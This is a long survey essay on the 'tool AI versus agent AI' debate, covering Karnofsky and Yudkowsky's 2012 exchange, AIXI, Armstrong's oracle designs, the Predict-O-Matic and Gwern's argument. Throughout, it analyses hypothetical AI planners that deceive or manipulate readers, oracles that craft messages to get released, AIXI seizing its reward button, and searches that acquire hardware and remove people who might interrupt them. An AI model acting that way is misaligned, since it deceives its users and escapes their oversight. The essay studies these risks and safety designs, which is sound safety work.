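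Many people told Karnofsky that an AGI would come from a program rewriting its own code, and that this would inevitably produce an agent. He rejected both claims. He noted that self-improving programs had not led to many "explosions" so far. To judge whether a change to its code made it more intelligent in general, a program would need either a formal account of intelligence or an enormous amount of trial and error in the real world, so he expected any program that could do this to already be useful as a tool. Programmers could also put a tool through a self-improvement process that stopped after a set number of rounds and produced a new tool.

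A process of that kind executes something, since the program changes its own code without approval for each change. If the process has a fixed stopping point, this needn't give the program any aim beyond its own code. A more serious difficulty is that Karnofsky expected people to write the important parts themselves, by working out how humans predict and implementing that method on better hardware. If a program instead develops through training or by modifying itself, there may be no boundary between step 1 and the later steps, and programmers would have to find out whether the steps can be separated.

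Some critics told Karnofsky that a planner might need more information to score its options and that gathering it could be dangerous. He replied that a tool works with the data it has and, if more would help, can list what to collect and why. For example, a route planner with an old map might print a note that someone should check the road from B to G. Karnofsky was willing to let a tool perform a few simple, safe actions to get data, such as querying a Google service, and to let people skip some of their reviews once experience had shown that the process worked. Each of these steps lets the program do a little more on its own, so at some point the system becomes an agent in collecting data, even if it still only reports its plans.

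**The program must not choose the summary to raise P.** Suppose P is whether the driver who distrusts the road through B reaches G. If step 2 looks for the printout most likely to get the driver there, the program will recommend the route through A, whatever step 1 found. It would then be influencing the driver for the sake of P, even though it controls no motors. Karnofsky's step 2 avoids this because it reports what step 1 calculated. But he also wanted the summary to be user-friendly, and a very capable program might have to compare many possible explanations to find a clear one. His argument still holds if the program scores them for accuracy and clarity, but not if it scores them by what the reader goes on to do. Later writers examined the second possibility in detail.

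When all three conditions hold, the identity claim is true only in the sense of selection. The program picks the action with the highest score, but it doesn't choose its words for their effect on P, and it executes nothing. It stops after printing its report, so it doesn't persist, and it has no commitment to P that would carry over to the user's next question. A better `prediction_function` would improve the plans without making the claim true in any other sense, as long as the function only computes predictions from the data it receives. Whether a planner powerful enough to count as an AGI could meet the conditions is a separate question. Yudkowsky read the same pseudocode much less favourably in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, where he called the proposal a "non-self-modifying planning Oracle".

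Karnofsky told Tallinn that the program would still be "enormously dangerous", because it would help its users get whatever they wanted. He was more worried about someone using it to take control of the world than about someone connecting it to a master program.

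## Yudkowsky's reply of June 2012 and the discussion that followed

Yudkowsky answered Karnofsky in June 2012 with *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*. He never states in it that a powerful planner is already an agent, though people often remember the post that way. He was mainly defending the Singularity Institute against the charge that it had neglected an obvious option. He argued that building a safe planner would take nearly the same skills as building a safe agent, and that planners have hidden dangers of their own. He also pointed out that hardly any of the well-known people who had thought about advanced AI regarded tool AI as the obvious solution. He concluded that the world needed full-time specialists who could judge such designs.

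Throughout his reply, Yudkowsky treated showing a plan and carrying it out as different designs. He wanted specialists to work out, among other things, how much the risk changes when an AI's plans have to go through a human. He wrote that he had thought a good deal about what a person's approval adds but hadn't made much progress on stating it precisely. He would have had little reason to try if he believed that planning and pursuing were the same in every sense.

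In the passage closest to the identity claim, Yudkowsky asks readers to forget English phrases like "planning Oracle" and look at the mathematics. He describes a program with a webcam for input, a monitor for output, and criteria for a good result that cover some combination of the monitor, the people looking at it and the rest of the world. He is right that a reassuring name doesn't change what the program computes, but much depends on which combination the criteria cover. The route planner's criteria cover the roads on its map, while another program with the same monitor could have criteria that cover the driver.

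### The search, the cube and the four parts

Karnofsky's pseudocode tries every possible action. Yudkowsky objected that no program could do this on a hard problem, so the plan would depend partly on the search method. His example was weighted A*, which multiplies every estimate of the remaining distance by a fixed number to finish sooner.

To see the effect on the map with four towns, suppose that the estimate at A is 3 instead of 4, which still doesn't exceed the true remaining cost of 6. Ordinary A* returns the route through B at a cost of 7, as before. If the program doubles every estimate, A's total is 2 + 6 = 8 and B's is 5 + 4 = 9, so it examines A first and finds G at a cost of 8. Since 8 is less than 9, it stops and returns the route through A. Both runs use the same map and objective, but the second returns a worse plan by that objective.

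Selection therefore comes in degrees, since the doubled program picks a route partly because it scores well on its objective and partly because it is easy to find. This matters for safety because people who check an objective carefully may still get a plan they didn't expect. It doesn't support the identity claim, because a planner that accepts an easily found plan is, if anything, less strictly guided by its objective than Karnofsky's idealized loop.

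Yudkowsky's second example was Rubik's Cube. A plan for solving the cube is easy to score by counting its moves, but nobody can tell just by looking at a scrambled cube the smallest number of moves that would solve it. By his account, mathematicians took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to produce an algorithm that solves every position in 20 or fewer.

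Yudkowsky took this as a reason to doubt Karnofsky's idea of running the human method of prediction on better hardware. The brain's planning method would not produce 20-move solutions to a Rubik's Cube, however fast it ran. People found such solutions by studying the structure of the cube and writing a program that works quite differently from a brain. To beat humanity's best solutions, a planner would therefore have to do original computer science and write its own code.

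One commenter thought this went too far, because automated theorem provers have produced results that no human had found, and a similar program might do well on the cube without doing research or rewriting itself. That seems plausible for the cube, which has fixed rules, but less so for designing a molecular machine or outwitting a human strategist, which Yudkowsky also had in mind. Another commenter noted that a system that spends a long time generating ideas and running experiments on programs it has written seems both more effective and riskier than a chess program with a fixed search.

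Such a system would keep trying new lines of research when others failed, and would execute the programs it wrote along the way. But, like A* looking for a route, it would persist only at *finding* a solution, and could work on a scrambled cube for a year without turning a face. Whether the research stays inside the computer depends on what the programs can reach. Yudkowsky noted that humans invent better algorithms without modifying their own brains, so he wasn't claiming that research requires a machine to rewrite itself.

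The reply's list of four unexplained parts can be sorted in the same way:

| Part of the planner | What it has to do | Sense of pursuing it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Grasping the request | Turn the user's words into an objective | Selection, since it supplies the rule for picking plans |
| World model | Predict what each action would lead to | None by itself |
| Planning element | Find a good plan without trying every action | Selection, plus persistence in looking for an answer if the search turns into research |
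| Explaining | Tell the user about the plan | Influence, if the program picks its statements by their effect on the user |

The first two parts are harder than they look. If a request concerns the person who made it, the program has to find that person in its own model of the universe. An agent would have to solve this problem too, and Yudkowsky wrote of the two designs that "the insides would look a lot more similar than the outsides". Karnofsky could agree, since step 1 of his tool was the same as step 1 of his agent. They disagreed about what follows from this similarity. Yudkowsky inferred that a planner needs the same specialists as an agent, and one can accept that inference without concluding that the planner has the same aims as an agent.

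### Explaining a plan

Yudkowsky's best argument concerns the fourth part, the display. When Karnofsky said that Google Maps has no "utility" it seeks to maximize, he meant the whole package, "including the display of the map itself", as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* quotes him. A route is easy to display. But if Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, recommends a pawn move and the user asks why, the accurate answer is a tree of billions of possible continuations, with a rating at the end of each. If a planner recommends a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure cancer, people may be unable to check even that the protein will fold as predicted.

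Yudkowsky expected that after a dozen answers of this kind, the users would ask for plans they could understand. The program would then need some way to choose among possible explanations. In his rough description, it would model the user and the universe, predict how well the user's beliefs would match the universe after each explanation, and select an explanation on that basis. Described this more exactly, a program that "describes the consequences" is comparing ways it could affect a person's mind.

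The reply borrows an example from a commenter, in which a patient asks a program for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program answers that death is almost certainly unavoidable. The patient gives up and commits suicide, which makes the prediction accurate and gets rid of the disease at no cost. Yudkowsky added that a program aiming for good results could tell a useful falsehood, and that one aiming for the user's happiness could persuade people to take drugs.

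This argument shows that any planner that chooses its words for their effect on the reader is influencing the reader. It doesn't apply to a program that prints the chosen route in a fixed format, and Yudkowsky didn't say that it did. The dispute is therefore about whether a fixed procedure could make a very capable planner understandable, as Karnofsky proposed in the comments.

Karnofsky had also relied on the observation that most software already works as a tool. Yudkowsky gave counterexamples: a computer doesn't ask before it reallocates memory, a car applies stability control without suggesting it first, and trading programs place orders in microseconds. He thought human advice was usually not worth the trouble of getting it. These are good reasons to expect people to build systems that execute plans, but they don't show that searching for a plan includes executing it.

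### AIXI with a printer

To make the argument more exact, Karnofsky chose the most formal agent available. AIXI is the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal agent. Nobody can build it, because no computer could finish its calculations, but the definition leaves nothing vague. AIXI receives inputs, some of which count as reward, and sends outputs. It considers every program that would have produced the inputs it has received so far, and gives short programs more weight than long ones. For a single step, each possible output a gets a score

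score(a) = the sum, over all these programs q, of 2^(−length of q) × (the reward that q predicts after a)

and AIXI sends the output with the highest score. Suppose that only two programs fit the past. One is 3 bits long and predicts a reward of 1 after the output "0" and no reward after "1". The other is 5 bits long and predicts the reverse. Then "0" scores 1/8, "1" scores 1/32, and AIXI sends "0". The full definition adds up the rewards over many future steps.

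Karnofsky's comment below *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* proposed a program that would

1. compute AIXI's optimal policy, meaning a rule that gives an output for every possible history;
2. print the policy in readable form, by a fixed procedure that no utility function drives;
3. answer questions such as "What will be its effect on X?" by another fixed procedure, using AIXI's own probabilities; and
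4. contain nothing that could carry the policy out.

People would inspect the policy, adjust the program until the policy looked safe, and then carry out the policy by other means. If the program proved reliable over many rounds, they might automate more of the process. Karnofsky thought this was better than developing a theory of Friendliness before anyone had a working AGI, because people could learn from experiments.

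Yudkowsky called the first step the main problem. AIXI's score depends only on its inputs, so people could make it optimize any feature of its "sense data" but not a feature of the outside world. The small example does not specify what in the world produces the reward. He gave the example of the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, in which a small pattern called a glider travels across the grid. Even with unlimited computing power, he said, nobody knew how to specify a program that would aim to fill this world with gliders rather than to receive inputs that indicate gliders, unless its designers told it beforehand what its world was made of.

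Yudkowsky had a separate objection to printing the plan. AIXI's plans are "naked motor outputs", and its model of the world mixes programs that may describe the world in any terms. In the example, the printed plan would be "0". To turn that into advice, something has to connect the output to events people recognize. He suspected this would require reasoning about which statements people would understand and which they would misunderstand.

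To answer the questions about effects, a program must decide what to leave out. Yudkowsky imagined two plans for getting his grandmother out of a burning house, only one of which spares her music collection. A program with no information that people value music may not mention the loss. If it lists every consequence instead, the list will be too long to read. So the program needs information about what its users care about to describe a plan usefully. This is a strong argument that the task is difficult, but it shows only that the program must *represent* those values. The detective in Anscombe's example could also note what a shopper likes without wanting any of it himself.

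Karnofsky answered that ordinary software already copes with both problems. Google Maps works from limited inputs, and nobody could follow a full printout of its calculations, but it makes good predictions about the outside world and displays them understandably. Yudkowsky replied that the winning entry for the Netflix Prize, a competition to predict film ratings, blended 107 algorithms, and that people would struggle to explain its predictions. He also distrusted arguments by analogy, because everyone has a favourite analogy. He expected that keeping parts of his own hypothetical AI understandable would account for perhaps 30% of the total trouble. Karnofsky guessed that the Netflix programmers had good interfaces for understanding their system, and asked for real examples where his approach had failed.

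Another commenter put the difficulty better than Yudkowsky had, and argued that an interface for routes works because its programmers already know that a line on a map is useful to show. A planner for every kind of problem would need some standard of usefulness to determine what to show, and if that standard were wrong, the program might get users to accept bad plans. This seems right, and it makes the fixed procedure in Karnofsky's second step the least certain part of his proposal. Someone else thought Yudkowsky had exaggerated the obscurity, because people could sample the programs in AIXI's sum and read them, though they would probably be hard to follow.

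The exchange is strong evidence about Yudkowsky's own view. Karnofsky had described a program that computes the complete plan of a reward-maximizing agent and only prints it. Yudkowsky had an ideal opportunity to say that such a program would itself be pursuing reward, but he didn't. He objected instead that the plan would serve the wrong objective and that nobody could read it. He even allowed that someone might develop a superhuman planner whose thoughts people could translate without any algorithm that reasons about human understanding, though he thought this would at least be hard.

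Elsewhere in the thread, a commenter suggested that AIXI would count as a tool if its outputs were connected only to a monitor. The reply was that it would still be an agent, because it would choose whatever display best served its goal. A program would be a tool if it identified and displayed AIXI's best action by a method that wasn't itself open-ended and goal-directed. In the small example, both machines do the same calculation, but the first displays "0" because it predicts a reward for doing so, while the second prints "AIXI would send 0" regardless of any reward for printing it.

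AIXI also shows that an agent can plan very well without protecting itself. Its definition places the agent outside the world it acts on, and Yudkowsky remarked that AIXI might therefore drop an anvil on its own head. He still thought a running AIXI would be deadly, and wrote that Hutter had come to accept that it would kill its users and seize its reward button. Commenters who asked Hutter reported that he denied having said this.

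### Who said that a planner is already an agent

Karnofsky's last summary in the thread is the best guide to who argued what. He listed his disagreements with Yudkowsky, then turned to two objections he had seen only in the comments. The first was that tool AI is incoherent, conceptually impossible or no different from an oracle. The second was that agents would outcompete tools because agents don't have to wait for people. He wrote that the Institute did not appear to have addressed either objection in its official replies. He thought the first objection was wrong but admitted he had had limited success in making his own idea precise.

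Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the Institute and had contributed to Yudkowsky's post, published a longer answer to Karnofsky on 10 July 2012. In the discussion of it, he summed up their case on tool AI by saying that tools have safety problems of their own and that understanding such proposals is part of a Friendly AI programmer's job. This summary is accurate and does not include the claim that computing a plan for a goal is already pursuing that goal.

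A commenter on Karnofsky's original post came much closer with the slogan that any sufficiently advanced tool is indistinguishable from an agent. Yudkowsky, who seems to have written one of the replies, preferred a weaker version, in which advanced tools and advanced agents would be indistinguishable mostly in how they go wrong, since both fail when their mathematics has the wrong shape. He explicitly left room for some difference in safety.

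The closest thing to an attribution is a critic's paraphrase, offered as an interpretation. It says Yudkowsky holds that an extraordinarily powerful tool would secretly be an agent, because informing users and manipulating them differ only semantically. The critic objected that this covers a small part of what Karnofsky had proposed. Many useful planners have no model of the user. Google Maps, for example, takes two endpoints and returns a route, and Yudkowsky had described no way for its algorithm to threaten anyone.

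One commenter asked how the critic knew that the dangerous part was small, and suggested that every tool powerful enough to be interesting might secretly be an agent. The critic answered that Yudkowsky would have had to argue exactly that, and to show it at least for Google Maps. Another commenter objected that Google Maps was irrelevant because the discussion was about AGI.

The critic's logic is sound, although the test is too strict. Someone who holds that computing a plan is already pursuing its goal can exempt today's route planners and make the claim only for very powerful planners. But they then need to argue that enough power makes a planner an agent, and examples of dangerous planners don't show that. Yudkowsky didn't need such an argument to conclude that there is work for specialists, since that follows if even some planners can harm people through their explanations.

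One commenter did argue from power, in a discussion of whether an AI could be powerful without consistently maximizing anything. Calling a system "powerful", the commenter wrote, already presupposes optimization, so there must be something like an optimizer in it. If that optimizer is strong enough and nothing contains it, its goal will eventually crowd out every other tendency around it. The first claim, like Yudkowsky's argument of 2008, establishes only selection. The second assumes influence, execution and persistence, because it describes something that keeps acting on its surroundings. It therefore does not apply to a search that only produces a list of roads.

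A commenter who doubted that anyone could define the difference between an adviser and an agent made a more careful argument. A planner that advises a general on where to place air defences has to remember what it learned in earlier sessions, and data in memory can change a program's behaviour as much as new code can. The planner also has to predict who will respond to the enemy's next move. A complicated position may be best if the general will come back for more advice, but a general who will be alone may need a simple one. So even a pure adviser has to take its own future behaviour into account, much as an agent does.

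This shows that a good adviser may need to appear in its own world model. A route planner could likewise send a driver to B because it predicts that she will ask again from there. Together, the two recommendations would form a longer plan that could continue despite obstacles such as a closed road. But the plan continues only because the driver comes back, and if she goes home instead, the planner does nothing more to get her to G.

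The commenter had ended by doubting that the distinction was coherent, since nobody could state it precisely. Yudkowsky replied with a precise statement of it. An oracle determines which *action* would produce the most utility and then outputs a description of that action. An agent determines which *output* would produce the most utility and then outputs that. For the driver who distrusts the road through B, the oracle prints the route through B, and the agent prints the route through A.

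## Two ways to score a plan: if carried out, or if shown to a reader (2012 to 2019)

Yudkowsky's distinction between scoring an action and scoring an output depends on a planner being able to score actions without scoring outputs. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued in 2012 that a very capable planner would have to take its readers into account even if nobody had given it aims of its own.

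In *Tools versus agents*, Armstrong imagined a plan that begins with killing Abdul, then Beatrice, then Claude, and then everyone else. An agent could start on it at once, but people following it on a tool's advice would grow suspicious after a couple of deaths and stop, however well the instructions hid their purpose. The planner would rank such a plan low because people would abandon it before it achieved its goal. The top-ranked plans would be ones that people can't stop or, more likely, don't want to stop until it is too late. Armstrong added that the planner is itself one of its users' resources, so plans that keep bringing them back for more advice will tend to score well. He wrote that the AI may have no preferences, but "its plans will have preferences" about how people use it in future.

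A list of steps can't literally prefer anything, so Armstrong's point seems to be that when a program picks plans by their results, the plans it picks will share certain features, much as fast routes tend to use motorways. This is only selection unless a plan's score depends on how people react to reading it. Commenters on the post soon asked whether it would.

One commenter answered that a tool only has to report correctly which plans would give the highest P, Karnofsky's name for whatever quantity the user cares about. The report itself doesn't have to maximize P, so it can correctly rank first a plan that every reader would reject. Another commenter replied that if P includes how people respond to seeing the plan, the consequences of showing it count toward its score, whatever we call the program. Both seem right, and together they suggest a better test than the words "tool" and "agent".

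### The two rules

Let U be the planner's objective, a a plan, and d a display, meaning a plan together with the words that present it. A planner can

- use the score if carried out: choose the plan a that maximizes U(outcome if people execute a); or
- use the score if shown: choose the display d that maximizes E[U(outcome) | the program shows d].

E[…] is an expected value, the average over everything that might happen, weighted by probability. If readers either follow a plan to the end or refuse it, and a refusal is worth 0, then

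score if shown = (probability that readers accept the plan, given d) × (score if carried out).

Suppose that a planner finds three plans, X, Y and Z, and that it could also describe X misleadingly.

| Display | Score if carried out | Probability that readers accept | Score if shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, described accurately | 10 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Y, described accurately | 8 | 0.5 | 4 |
| Z, described accurately | 6 | 0.9 | 5.4 |
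| X, described misleadingly | 10 | 0.95 | 9.5 |

A planner that scores plans by their value if carried out picks X, which is worth 10, although nine readers in ten will refuse it. The misleading description doesn't affect this choice, because it doesn't change what X is worth if carried out. A planner that scores plans by their value if shown to a reader picks Z when it can only describe plans accurately. Once the misleading description is available, it picks that instead, because it scores 9.5 and Z scores 5.4.

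Scoring a plan by what would happen if it were shown to a reader doesn't always lead to bad advice. A doctor does something similar when she recommends a modest diet that her patient will keep to over an ideal one that he will drop within a week, and most of us would call her sensible. A commenter on Armstrong's post noted that a planner that considers whether its users will accept a plan wouldn't propose to kill all humans, since they would refuse. But a lie and a better plan can both raise the probability of acceptance, and the formula doesn't distinguish between them.

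Designers have a practical reason to score plans by what happens if they are shown to a reader. A program that prints only X has an expected result of 1, compared with 5.4 for one that prints only Z. Karnofsky's tool partly avoids this problem because it lists other high-scoring plans beside the best one. A reader who rejects X can consider Y or Z, and the program doesn't have to predict which one she will choose.

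Scoring a plan by what would happen if it were carried out gives a planner only selection, out of the listed senses. Scoring it by what would happen if it were shown to a reader adds influence, because the program then chooses its output for its effect on the world. This doesn't add execution, except in the broad sense in which showing someone a message is an act. It adds persistence only if the score covers many sessions, because the program might then use today's display to prepare for tomorrow's. Neither score involves commitment, since the user can replace U with another objective at any time.

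If a planner uses the score if shown, the identity claim is true of it in the sense of influence. This is because of the scoring rule and has little to do with how powerful the planning is. A news site that tries two headlines on its readers and keeps the one with more clicks uses the score if shown but does almost no planning, while a far more powerful program could use the score if carried out. When a commenter asked Armstrong to prove that a sufficiently powerful tool is indistinguishable in practice from an agent, the reply, apparently his own, was that he didn't think this was true and saw "some daylight" between the two, though not much.

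### What counts as carrying out a plan

A plan's score if carried out depends on what "carried out" means. Suppose plan X is worth 10 if finished and nothing if half done, and people who start it give up halfway four times in five. Plan Y is worth 8, and nobody gives up on it. If "carried out" means that every step happens, X scores 10 and the planner picks X. If it means that people start the plan and then behave as they normally would, X scores 0.2 × 10 = 2 and the planner picks Y.

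Like X here, Armstrong's murder plan fails because people start carrying it out and then stop. His argument therefore applies even to a planner that never chooses how to describe its plans, as long as its world model predicts how people will behave while they follow a plan. Such a planner will favour plans that people won't abandon, and one way to stop people abandoning a plan is to withhold information from them. The deception may then be a step in the plan itself, such as "tell the inspectors that the bridge is sound". An honest description would include that step, so readers could object to it if they noticed it among several thousand others.

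One suggested remedy is for the program to plan as though it controlled the minds of the people who will act. It works out what they could do to reach the goal, without considering whether they would be willing to do it, then expresses the plan by fixed rules. This works for a Rubik's Cube but poorly for a twenty-hour drive, where the program should predict that the driver will need to sleep. Any program that plans human affairs has to predict some human behaviour, often including that of the people who read the plan. Designers would have to specify which parts of that behaviour the program predicts and which it assumes.

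The difficulty disappears when the subject doesn't involve people. A commenter on Armstrong's post described a program that receives a set of axioms and a statement, tries to prove or disprove the statement as fast as possible, and then returns to its initial state. The program could be extremely clever, but it has no information about readers, so it couldn't score a proof by how well people would receive it.

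A program can also come to score plans by what would happen if they were shown to a reader, even if nobody programmed it to do so. For example, a route service might recommend different routes to different drivers to prevent traffic jams, and adjust itself according to where they actually go. If sending people past their favourite shops happens to spread the traffic well, the service will learn to do it. Its code might still appear to only find a route from S to G, while its training rewards whatever displays get drivers to behave in ways that prevent jams.

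Armstrong raised another problem in 2014, in *Tools want to become agents*. He argued that the best plan for almost any goal would be to turn the planner into an agent with that goal, since the planner is the cleverest resource its users have. A commenter objected that a tool told to make a million paperclips *and stop* would not create an agent that goes on making them. The reply was that an instruction to suggest a plan and stop limits what the planner does, but not what the plan can contain. That is correct, and it applies even if readers' reactions don't affect the score. Later writers built a separate argument on plans of this kind.

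### Bostrom on tools that search

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a tool AI as a system "not designed to exhibit goal-directed behaviour" and assumed that a powerful one would work by search. He saw two dangers. The search might find something that meets the user's criterion in a way the user never intended. A sophisticated search might also have to manage its own process, including what to explore first, which data to gather and how to use its computing power. A program looking for the best way to conduct its search could produce a plan to acquire more hardware and remove the people who might interrupt it. Bostrom thought such a program would look less like a tool and more like an agent, and that it might be better to build an agent on purpose than to let one emerge by accident.

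The worry about self-management involves a third score. A program that manages its own search scores the steps of that search by how likely they are to lead to an answer, as A* does when it examines B before G. A*'s only options are towns on a map, so a better version with the same options would still never order more computers. Bostrom's scenario requires options that affect things outside the search, and something that carries them out. A program with both would have execution and probably persistence, but in pursuit of an answer. Whether it also pursued the goal the user had asked about would be a separate question.

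One reader of the book proposed a way to avoid some of the deception that people feared. If the user wants paperclips, the program should search for a plan that would make a lot of them if the user carried it out, rather than for text that would lead to a lot of them if the user read it. The program would then rank a plan that sounds terrible above a persuasive one if the first would make more paperclips. The same reader doubted that a powerful tool has to search for plans at all. A person could tell a program what she intends to do, and the program could describe the main consequences, choosing its words only for accuracy.

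### Answers scored only when nobody reads them

Choosing words for accuracy is safe only if the words don't affect what they describe. LessWrong's *Self Fulfilling/Refuting Prophecies* defines a self-fulfilling prophecy as one that becomes more likely because someone made it, and a self-refuting prophecy as one that becomes less likely. *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* quotes legal scholars Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale on credit scores, which can cause the financial distress they predict because a person with a low score has to pay more to borrow. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) describes Bob, who doesn't do something if he sees a prediction that he probably will, and does it if he sees that he probably won't. A machine predicts Bob with 99% accuracy as long as he hasn't seen its answers, but if he always manages to rebel, no answer it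 shows him can be right.

So designers can score a predictor in two ways, just as they can a planner. They can measure how accurate its answer would be if nobody read it, or how accurate the answer turns out to be after people have read it. Under the second method, the best answer may be one that comes true because people read it.

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, found a way to give a program only the first kind of score. They assumed the worst about it. Their oracle is an agent that maximizes reward, and at least one message would get its users to release it. In an ordinary design, sending that message would earn the oracle the highest possible reward. They called their alternative a counterfactual oracle, and it works like this:

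1. Someone asks about a number F, such as a company's profit next year, and the oracle writes down an answer o.
2. Occasionally, with some small probability, an "erasure" occurs. Nobody sees o. An automatic system waits until F is known, compares it with o, and rewards the oracle for accuracy.
3. Otherwise, the oracle gets a reward of 0 and shuts down, and only then do people read o.

The reward is R = I × S(F, o), where I is 1 if an erasure occurs and 0 otherwise. S is a proper scoring rule, meaning its expected value is highest when the answer o equals the expected value of F. One such rule is −(F − o)². If F is equally likely to be 4 or 8, the expected score is −4 for the answer 6 and −8 for the answer 8.

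A manipulative message now gains the oracle nothing, because the reward is 0 whenever people read the answer, whatever they do next. The answer affects the reward only when it is erased, so the best answer is E[F | erasure], the expected value of F given that nobody reads the answer. The oracle can't change F in that case by choosing different words. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that this assumes the oracle can't manipulate the automatic scoring system.

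They tested the idea with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the prediction, company number i made a profit of 26 − i. If people saw it, the profit was 70% of that figure plus 60% of the prediction. Company 20 would therefore make 6 if the prediction stayed hidden, but if a prediction of 6 was published, it would make 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. During training, the error on hidden predictions fell to zero, but the error on published ones did not.

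An oracle trained on its published answers would have learned to make predictions that come true once people have read them. For company 20, the only such prediction p satisfies p = 4.2 + 0.6p, so p = 10.5. If the oracle published that prediction, the company would make 10.5 and the oracle would look perfectly accurate. The counterfactual oracle looks less accurate because it leaves out its own influence on the company.

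This is good evidence that designers can separate accuracy from influence, even in a system they assume is an agent with a dangerous goal. But the method works better for forecasts than for plans. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that a question like "Will this medical treatment work?" gets a useful answer only if someone tests the treatment after an erasure. Scoring a plan this way would require someone to carry it out without anyone having read the oracle's answer. People must also not react to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question, because the first oracle might anticipate this and predict a world in which people read the second oracle's answer.

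*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) observes that people who ask about future risks hope for self-refuting prophecies, and that an oracle that ignores its readers is suited to providing them, odd as it seems to want a forecast of what will happen if nobody reads it when the purpose is prevention. The paper also describes a variant in which erasures occur only in the system's planning model.

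Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, does score answers by what happens after people read them, but it restricts the oracle to a list of answers that people believe to be safe. In the example with X, Y and Z, a program that could print only one of those three letters would have no way to misdescribe X, so it would pick Z. It would still influence its readers, but only through its choice of letter. The oracle's reward must depend only on its next answer, because a series of harmless answers might add up to a dangerous one. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's example, two oracles each supply 5 bits of a 10-bit answer. People may have decided that any 5-bit message is safe, but the two oracles together can produce 1,024 different 10-bit messages.

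A short list doesn't prevent self-fulfilling answers, either. If the oracle names the company whose shares will do best next week, investors may rush to buy them. Armstrong and O'Rourke write that in the worst cases the oracle is "not so much describing the outcome, but determining it".

### The Predict-O-Matic

Abram Demski, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asked whether this could happen in a machine that nobody had designed to care about its effects. In his short story "The Parable of Predict-O-Matic", posted on LessWrong in October 2019, a company is building a machine to predict everything from the weather to politics. An intern objects that once everyone uses the machine, its answers will shape events. Several different predictions might each come true if the machine announced them, so it will have to choose between futures somehow. An engineer replies that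 the machine never calculates how likely an event is given that it predicts the event, and that it only adjusts itself to reduce its errors.

The engineer may be right about the code and still wrong about the result. A commenter on a later essay illustrated this with a machine that has to predict A or B on each of many rounds. If it predicts A, then A happens 99% of the time. If it predicts B, then B always happens. The machine doesn't know that its predictions have any effect. It just estimates how often B happens and predicts B with that frequency. If it predicts B on a fraction q of the rounds, the frequency of B is

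q + 0.01 × (1 − q),

which is larger than q unless q is 1. Starting from q = 0.5, the machine observes B on about 50.5% of rounds and raises its estimate. The same thing happens at the new estimate, and in the long run it predicts B every time.

If A is a boom and B is a slump, this machine's predictions have led its users into a permanent slump, although predicting a boom would have been right 99% of the time. The machine never compared the two futures, so it lacks influence as defined earlier, which requires choosing outputs for their effects. The slump comes from the feedback loop between the machine's predictions and its users' responses. This loop could badly harm people even if the identity claim is true in no sense beyond selection.

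John_Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, defended the engineer's side and offered the prize to the first commenter who could explain clearly enough how things might go wrong. He expected such a machine to treat itself like any other object. Its world model might include a Predict-O-Matic that makes good predictions, but nothing would identify that object as the machine itself. If the machine tried to simulate this object in detail, the simulation would have to contain another simulation, and so on without end. That would make the machine useless for such questions, but not necessarily dangerous.

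One commenter answered that the machine might need only a crude picture of itself. Suppose it somehow believes that the metal box on the desk, which is the machine itself, always gives the self-fulfilling answer that leads to the most paperclips. Someone asks how likely her digital records are to survive for a century. That depends on how well she protects them, which depends on what the box tells her, so the machine works out what the box would say. A low probability would make her rely on paper records, which need paperclips, so the box would give the lowest probability that would prove accurate once she heard it. The machine gives that answer, which makes its belief about the box correct. The example starts from an unlikely belief, but it shows that a machine could come to choose its answers for their effects without detailed knowledge of itself. The follow-up essay *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies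 Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness* also warns that a belief in extremely good predictors could lead to self-fulfilling prophecies.

Another exchange below John_Maxwell's essay concerned training. If engineers train the machine on a fixed set of old records, its answers can't affect the data used to correct it, and the commenter agreed that it would probably go on ignoring itself. But if the engineers publish its predictions about the future and correct it by what happens next, a version that happens to find self-fulfilling answers will make fewer errors, and training will favour it. John_Maxwell replied that this sounded more like reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the results of its actions, and wasn't the design he had in mind. The commenter thought that engineers might well build it anyway and believe they were still only training a predictor.

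## Search, control and goal-directedness are told apart (2016 to 2020)

Engineers have a reason to let a planner learn from the effects of its answers, since this may make it a better planner. Gwern's 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* is the best-known case for this. Gwern expected AIs that only compute and advise to lose out to AIs that act, partly for economic reasons. If human review takes half the time of each trading decision, even an infinitely fast program can only double the overall speed. In "advanced chess", where people and chess programs play as teams, people at first chose most of the moves. From about 2007, teams increasingly lost because their human member made a mistake, sometimes by misclicking. Gwern was predicting what people will build and buy, which has little bearing on whether computing a plan for a goal is already pursuing that goal.

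Gwern's other argument, the strongest for the identity claim in these years, is that acting makes a system better at thinking. A neural network can choose which parts of an image to examine closely and how long to keep computing. It can also choose which data to learn from. An image classifier that has seen 99 dogs and one cat would learn more from another cat than from another dog. Gwern cites a theoretical result that, on a toy problem, choosing the examples cuts the number needed for an error of ε from roughly 1/ε to roughly log(1/ε).

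For a route planner, the toy problem might be a mountain road that is clear up to some point and covered in snow after it. To find that point to within a thousandth of the road's length, the program would need about a thousand reports from random places. If it can choose where to ask, it asks about the midpoint, then the middle of the half that contains the snow line, and so on. Ten questions are enough, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

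Gwern also offers what he calls a trivial proof that an agent can do at least as well as a tool. An agent can always restrict itself to communicating, as a tool does, and it does better when other actions help. He adds that the agent needs enough data to learn when acting is useless and a long enough horizon to make exploring worthwhile.

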